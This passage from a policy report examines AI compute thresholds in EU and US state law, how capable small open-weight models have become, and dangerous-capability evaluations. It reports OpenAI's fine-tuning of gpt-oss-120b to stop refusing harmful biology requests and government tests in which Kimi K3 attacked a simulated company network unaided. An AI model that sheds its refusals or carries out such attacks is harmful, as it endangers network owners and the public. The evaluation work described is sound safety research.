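A company that distilled a competitor's closed model might not have known whether the teacher met the definition by using more than 10^26 operations or costing more than $100 million, since developers of closed models seldom publish these figures. It could also have argued that its smaller model was not "similar or equivalent" to the teacher. The definition covered only supervised learning, so it left out methods in which the teacher only scores the student's attempts.

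The clause would have mattered most for large developers that distil their own frontier models. Under the signed text, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. That ban would have covered a distilled model with 30 billion parameters, which is at the upper end of the small range. A large developer also had to describe how it tested whether a frontier model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. That other model could have been a distilled one.

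### Why New York removed it

Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature amend it. New York governors often use such "chapter amendments" as an alternative to a veto. According to Lapowsky, she first proposed replacing the entire text with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. City & State (2025) described a near stalemate, after which legislative leaders restored some of what she had removed. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (California allows 15 days) and higher penalties for repeat violations, but not the distillation clause.

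Hochul publicly gave clarity and consistency as her reasons. She objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She also said that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a step towards less patchwork policy in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

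Federal pressure made a common standard more attractive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump had ordered federal agencies eight days before the signing to challenge state AI laws that hindered a light national standard. A campaign group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also running an advertisement against Bores, then a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the group had scared Hochul, while her spokesperson said campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

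None of these public reasons involves distillation. The clause seems to have been dropped because SB 53 had nothing like it, and no one is on record as judging distilled models safe. Another of Lapowsky's sources complained that the change "let China off the hook". That complaint is only partly fair, given the $100 million spending condition and the difficulty of enforcing a New York penalty against a company in China.

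Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. By its own terms, the December text had taken effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed that version. The distillation clause was therefore law for about a week, at least on paper, before the amendment replaced the text and postponed the effective date to 1 January 2027.

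Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. Without the cost test, a model above 10^26 operations stays within the law as computing gets cheaper, which SB 1047 could not have guaranteed. But the amendment also replaced compute spending with revenue, so start-ups that spend heavily on training before they earn much now have only the lighter duties, instead of the full duties they would have had under the signed text.

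The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. But the Act applies only to frontier models, so the office cannot use these powers to regulate smaller ones. Axios reported that the law requires incident reports for "both big and small models", but it actually requires them from big and small developers of frontier models.

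Hochul also wrote in her approval message that if someone unconnected with the developer had modified an open-weight model before an incident, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. The amendment's reporting section does not include this allowance, although another clause lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Illinois and outside audits

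Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and counts compute the same way. As in California and New York, only large frontier developers face civil penalties. In Illinois, these are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

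Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which no state had required before, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor who has experience in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor examines unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Early versions of the California and New York laws included similar audits, according to the California committee's list and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

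An audit tests whether a developer keeps its own promises about its frontier models, so it won't produce information about the developer's smaller models. An auditor could find a developer fully compliant even if its framework did not mention its small open models.

Illinois also reserves the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" to the state, so cities and counties cannot add their own rules for them. That clause does not mention models below the threshold. California's ban on local rules similarly covers only frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. Neither clause would prevent a city from regulating a company that makes only small models, though other state or federal law might.

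## How capable are the open models that now fall below the thresholds?

Open models below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP can now match or beat the models that were above it in 2023 and 2024, and some of these open models run on a single gaming chip. The best large open models of early 2026 also outscore two models from early 2025 that exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Open models still trail the newest closed ones by about three to seven months on most measures. Benchmarks somewhat overstate the abilities of open models, so their narrow leads in the comparisons below are weak evidence of greater capability.

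### Ten recent open models

The table lists ten open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, in order of training compute. The first four are small. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is calculated with the 6ND formula. The parameter and token counts come from the developers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
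|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 3.6 billion | Not published | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6.5% |
| Mistral Small 3 (Mistral AI, January 2025) | 24 billion | 8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, March 2025) | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek, April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
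| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai, December 2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba, July 2025 version) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 5.1 billion | Not published | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

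All ten models are above 10^23 FLOP, so the European Commission would presume they are general-purpose models. On these estimates, none is above 10^25, which is a tenth of the compute threshold for a frontier model under the American state laws. The large ones stay this low because they are mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as Gemma 3 27B, but training it took only 2.5 times as much compute.

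Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. It labels its estimates for gpt-oss, Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 "confident" and those for the other large models "likely". Where a developer has published the number of both active parameters and training tokens, the true error is probably smaller than the label suggests.

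DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too close to the European threshold to tell which side it falls on. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, but that figure excludes post-training. About 3% more compute would put the model over the threshold, and Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training used about 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model from the same company. V4-Pro may therefore already be a systemic-risk model.

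OpenAI did not publish token counts for gpt-oss, but it reported that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $4 million at $2 an hour. Estimating compute from chip-hours requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. The resulting estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP could well be too high, because a model with 5.1 billion active parameters would need to train on 160 trillion tokens to use that much compute, several times more than other developers report.

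Stronger open models came out late in 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. A model of that size reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on 30 trillion tokens, which is no more than Alibaba and DeepSeek already use. The newest large open models are therefore probably near that threshold or slightly above it. Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

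### How many models are above 10^25?

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and lists 22 more that it believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The count is a minimum because its newest entries date from mid-2025, and the capability data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 include three other models with estimates above 10^25 FLOP: GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. Published totals can differ because people count at different dates and treat the uncertain group differently. Epoch AI counts a base model once, however many fine-tuned versions exist. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

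Developers of closed models seldom publish enough to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it for many of these models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such errors can change which side of a threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from February 2025, are on opposite sides of the American threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the count of 33 and 3.8 × 10^26 in the later capability data.

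xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Its successor, Grok 4, has the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI released both as closed models.

At least three of the 33 models have open weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. All three date from 2024, and much smaller open models have since caught up with them.

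### Scores at the thresholds, then and now

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship models of August 2025 and April 2026, are about 8 points apart. The table gives Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, rounded to whole points. These are not directly comparable with the newest scores, because Epoch AI changed its method in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

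| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | Closed | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters (December 2024) | Open | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131 |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | Open | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
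| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025 version) | Open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Closed | Not published | 158 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 5 points more than GPT-4 and was trained with about one twenty-third of the compute. Its 2-point lead over Llama 3.1 405B is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to treat them as level. Yet the AI Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk and imposes no safety duties for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

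The gap is clearer at the American threshold, where Kimi K2.5 scores 9 points higher than Grok 3 with about a sixtieth of the compute, and their error ranges do not overlap. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is less even, because the open models listed below it were trained to reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 was not. But if the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, the state laws would still treat it as the more dangerous model.

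For the small models in the first table, the most useful scores come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 31%. gpt-oss-20b scores 62%, and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 71%. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scores 61%. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3, which had little reasoning training, score only 43% and 46%, although they are larger than gpt-oss-20b and used more training compute.

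### Why the same compute now buys more

Part of the improvement comes from ordinary pre-training. Developers filter their data more carefully and use better model designs and training algorithms, so models learn more from the same amount of compute.

They also train small models for much longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have used 20 times as much data per parameter as suggested by the Chinchilla scaling laws, which come from a 2022 study of how best to divide a fixed compute budget. Training a small model for this long uses training compute inefficiently, but the resulting model takes little compute to run. A compute threshold counts all of this extra training, since every extra token adds to the total.

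The other causes are harder to capture. Epoch AI analysed them in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When the AI Act was being drafted, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. They found three problems with relying on that relationship now. Some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others, developers spend compute on methods that the usual total leaves out, and a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computation available to it in use.

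#### Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a model works through problems step by step and is rewarded for correct results through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

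DeepSeek's models give firmer evidence because the company published how it made them. It built DeepSeek-R1 by giving DeepSeek-V3 reasoning training. By Epoch AI's estimates, this raised total compute by about 6%, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the index score by nearly 7 points. Extra pre-training made less difference to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The version with 405 billion parameters took 4.8 times as much compute as the one with 70 billion and scores less than 4 points higher. Even if post-training took 20% of R1's total compute, reasoning training raised the score far more than the same compute would have in pre-training.

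This advantage may shrink. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If developers keep increasing the compute they use for reasoning training, they will probably gain less from each operation, and their total training compute will move closer to the thresholds.

#### Distillation and synthetic data

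A small student model can learn from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token, as well as from text the teacher has written. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that comes next in ordinary text. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. A version that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs scores 62%. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions raised the original model's score to about 60% by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. The compute for that fine-tuning was negligible beside the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of the original training, so no compute threshold could be used to tell the two models apart.

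Generating synthetic data can take much more compute. It took about a quarter of Phi-4's pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. Microsoft generated the data with GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Phi-4's abilities therefore depend partly on GPT-4o's compute, which is not counted in Phi-4's 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot went further with Kimi K2, using models to generate whole training exercises with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

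Small models that depend on teachers in this way will keep improving only as long as someone trains better large models. They therefore usually trail the frontier by some months. Their reliance on teachers also helps explain why they improve so quickly without much compute of their own.

#### Computation and tools in use

A model that has learned to reason can spend more computation on a hard question, and a small model can do so cheaply. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, gpt-oss-20b can write 20,000 tokens of reasoning with:

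2 × (3.6 × 10^9) × 20,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B would use about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, nearly three times as much, to generate a direct answer of 500 tokens. Someone with one chip can therefore have a small model generate a long chain of reasoning, or run it many times and keep the best result.

Tools add further ability without any training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on a test when it could use tools. It also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as an example of software that makes the underlying model much more useful. Anyone can build similar software around an open model.

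### What the counting rules leave out

The Commission's guidelines addressed some of these points about a month before Epoch AI made them, but the rules still don't count much of the compute that makes small models capable. The table compares what counts toward the European 10^25 threshold with what counts under the three American state laws.

| Source of capability | EU AI Act, 10^25 test | State laws, 10^26 test |
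|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training and other post-training | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted if the data stays private | Not settled |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not counted | Almost certainly not counted |
| Training a reward model to score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Computation and tools in use | Not counted | Not counted |

Both counts treat an operation of reasoning training the same as an operation of pre-training. They measure how much compute the developer used, but not how much more the model gained from reasoning training than from the same amount of pre-training. A law could give reasoning compute extra weight, but nobody has measured a stable ratio for converting it to pre-training compute, and Epoch AI points out that the gain also depends on the quality of the base model and the reward model.

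A threshold that fell every year could account for better pre-training, but it would not solve these other problems. For most small models, the largest item left out of the count is the training of the teacher model. Including it would be awkward even if the developer knew the figure, because one teacher may have thousands of students, and its full total would be added to each student's.

In January 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that reasoning models would fit Article 51's wording on cumulative training compute only if regulators stretched it. The Commission has since settled the question for reinforcement learning. Caputo also warned that if progress no longer depended on ever larger pre-training runs, more companies would be able to build frontier models, and regulators could no longer watch just a few well-known developers. The short lag of the open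 developers fits that prediction, although the largest training runs have also continued to grow.

### How fast the required compute falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months). Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law, with an added term for progress over time, to more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from models published between 2012 and 2023.

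The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only the period before reasoning models appeared, and it measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what they can do.

To see what such rates imply, suppose that an ability took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023. December 2026 is 42 months later, so with a halving time of 8 months the requirement has halved 42 ÷ 8 = 5.25 times:

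10^25 ÷ 2^5.25 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

| Halving time | Halvings in 42 months | Compute needed for what took 10^25 | Compute needed for what would have taken 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8.4 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 5.25 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 8.8 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A small model could be trained with any of the amounts of compute in the third column. At the 12-month rate, a developer would need about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. At the fastest rate, the requirement would have fallen below even the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

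Phi-4 offers a rough check on the rate of progress. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and did at least as well with a twenty-third of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in less than five months. However, this is a single favourable comparison, and it leaves out the compute used for Phi-4's teacher model. Comparing the most efficient new model with an old one always makes progress look faster than it is for a typical developer.

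Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported a still faster pace in *Densing law of LLMs*. They defined a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. Among open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. This rate per parameter doesn't translate directly into training compute, because developers also trained on more tokens. If it did, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 would now take an implausibly small 2.4 × 10^21, enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The densing law is better evidence about which models will fit on a laptop or a phone than about where to set a compute threshold.

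*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that small models gained much less from new algorithms than these averages imply. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small training runs and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage is modest at small scale.

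This finding is consistent with the scores of recent small models. A run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than a laboratory experiment, so today's small models already benefit from much of the gain that comes with scale. Distillation also transfers abilities from larger models. But the finding is evidence against applying an 8-month halving to every model and ability. A team that trains a small model from scratch, without a stronger model to learn from, should expect slower progress.

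### How far open models trail the frontier

The most recent measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka, who writes on how language models work, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

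The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. The lag drops again when a better open model appears. An average over time is therefore more informative, and Epoch AI calculated one for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. A stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed one, gives six months.

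Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, about 4.4 months, using a different kind of evidence. Its data came from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single figure because it hides which abilities the open models have and which they lack.

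All these figures describe the best open model of any size, and the leaders are far too large for a home computer. In the latest dedicated measurement of models that fit on one consumer chip, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The index scores from early 2026 point to a lag at the upper end of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A model of that size fits on the same chip when compressed. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores about 145 in Epoch AI's data. The leading closed models had passed that level about 11 months earlier, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3.5 Flash also outscores Grok 3 by 6 points, although their error ranges overlap. A model with 3 billion active parameters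 would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold.

### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark questions and answers are often online, so a model may have been trained on them. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without copying any questions. Both raise the model's score more than its general ability, and small models distilled on exam-like problems are especially suspect. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag the frontier by somewhat longer than their scores suggest.

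Open models appear further behind when researchers keep the test questions secret. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared 8 private benchmarks with 9 public ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test it built from its own photographs of furniture assembly, which is also longer than the lag on the general index. Neither result proves that public test questions leaked into the open models' training data, since private tests may cover abilities that open developers neglect. But both suggest that the usual estimates of the lag are too short by a few months.

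Raschka and Epoch AI both note that closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves. Open models are therefore further behind the best models that exist than behind the best models anyone can buy.

User ratings offer a partial check on contamination, because they have no answer key to leak. On LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1,275 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 1,382. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the small model about 65% of the time. Voters reward style as well as substance and mostly ask everyday questions, so the ratings are poor evidence of ability in advanced science. Still, they make it unlikely that leaked test questions explain all of the small models' lead over GPT-4. Contamination could account for gpt-oss-120b's lead over Grok 3, which is only 2 points.

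## Can models below the thresholds cause the harms the laws are meant to prevent?

Open models below the thresholds can perform some of the tasks involved in causing the harms lawmakers feared, but nobody has publicly linked a small one to a catastrophe of the size the state laws describe. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because in 2026 a large open model completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help. In biology, open models do well on written questions but less well on practical laboratory problems. People have already used small models to harm others with fake sexual images, and probably through fraud, but neither harm meets the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

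The state laws and the EU list mostly the same dangers: serious cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU adds harmful manipulation.

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weak evidence that a model adds to these risks, because its user might have found the same answer in a textbook or another model. Trials give better evidence by measuring "uplift", the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who have only the internet. Records of actual attacks would be stronger still, but they rarely show which model was used.

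Most published tests of open models were also done on large ones, such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are below or very close to the European threshold. Government institutes tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models from mid-2026, but did not report how much compute was used to train them. Both models may be above the European threshold, but they are very probably below the American one.

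### Biological and chemical weapons

The most thorough public study of an open model below the thresholds is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, done before the company released the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed that the attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could spend a million dollars or more on further training. Using OpenAI's best methods, they trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology with a web browser. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and removing them did not lower the model's scores on general benchmarks.

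The researchers compared this version with human experts, other open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The altered model beat the expert baseline of only about 20% on long written questions about biological threats. It remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On those, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

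OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI expected the release to add little risk.

OpenAI had an interest in a result that would let it publish the model. On the other hand, few attackers could match its training methods. It also did not apply those methods to the other open models, so it probably underestimated what they could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or better tools might have raised the altered model's scores. They also warn against judging each release only by comparison with existing open models, because a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level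 even if no single one made much difference.

The study did not settle the question for small models. Wallace and colleagues focused on gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable than gpt-oss-20b, but only gpt-oss-20b is small by parameter count. They expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" might reach High capability.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may not prevent this. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without such a cut. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that strict filtering worked for specialised protein models, which are usually small and open, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

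#### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system it released in July 2025, as High in biology. A year later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that the open model GLM-5.2 had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.2 is about as good at biology as at other subjects, an open model has probably passed the level that OpenAI treated as High. This is an inference from general ability, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does not present its overall comparison as a finding about weapons.

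Closed frontier models have also advanced. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model scored higher than every human expert on the written tests. The results were less conclusive on tests that required the model to carry out a task.

The best evidence of uplift also comes from frontier models. AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus if they had AI models as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory. But the models struggled with one complete design task, and AISI cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK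 Assesses Risks*. The trial did not measure how much a small open model would have helped the same people.

Specialists disagree about how reassuring it is when a model does badly on practical problems. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn at the bench. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, the written knowledge on which gpt-oss-120b beat the experts matters more than its failures with protocols. Those failures are reassuring if hands-on skill is a real obstacle. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far existing benchmarks are from estimating real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how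 their group has moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands what people can do.

OpenAI's study did not test help with radiological or nuclear weapons, and nearly all its questions about weapons concerned biology.

### Cyberattacks by large open models

In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b was poor at carrying out cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles and then tested it on five simulated computer networks. Without hints, neither it nor o3 broke into any of them. The extra training barely improved its results on professional-level puzzles. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too early.

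Open models have improved since then. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with closed models. It included 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained novice could do to ones that usually need ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it.

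AISI's main simulation, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on the same simulation and on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The table gives results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

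| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of code on the target, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

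The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack route, and the test did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these results probably understate what the best open models can now do.

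One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, but an attacker can try again. At that rate, 20 attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. The attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

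Repeated attempts help more in some attacks than in others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might accept that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

These tests measure what a model can do on its own. They don't measure how much more an attacker could do with an open model than with closed models and existing hacking tools. An open model mainly adds freedom from supervision, since someone who runs it privately can remove its safeguards without anyone knowing. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare.

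### Small models and the flaws found by Mythos

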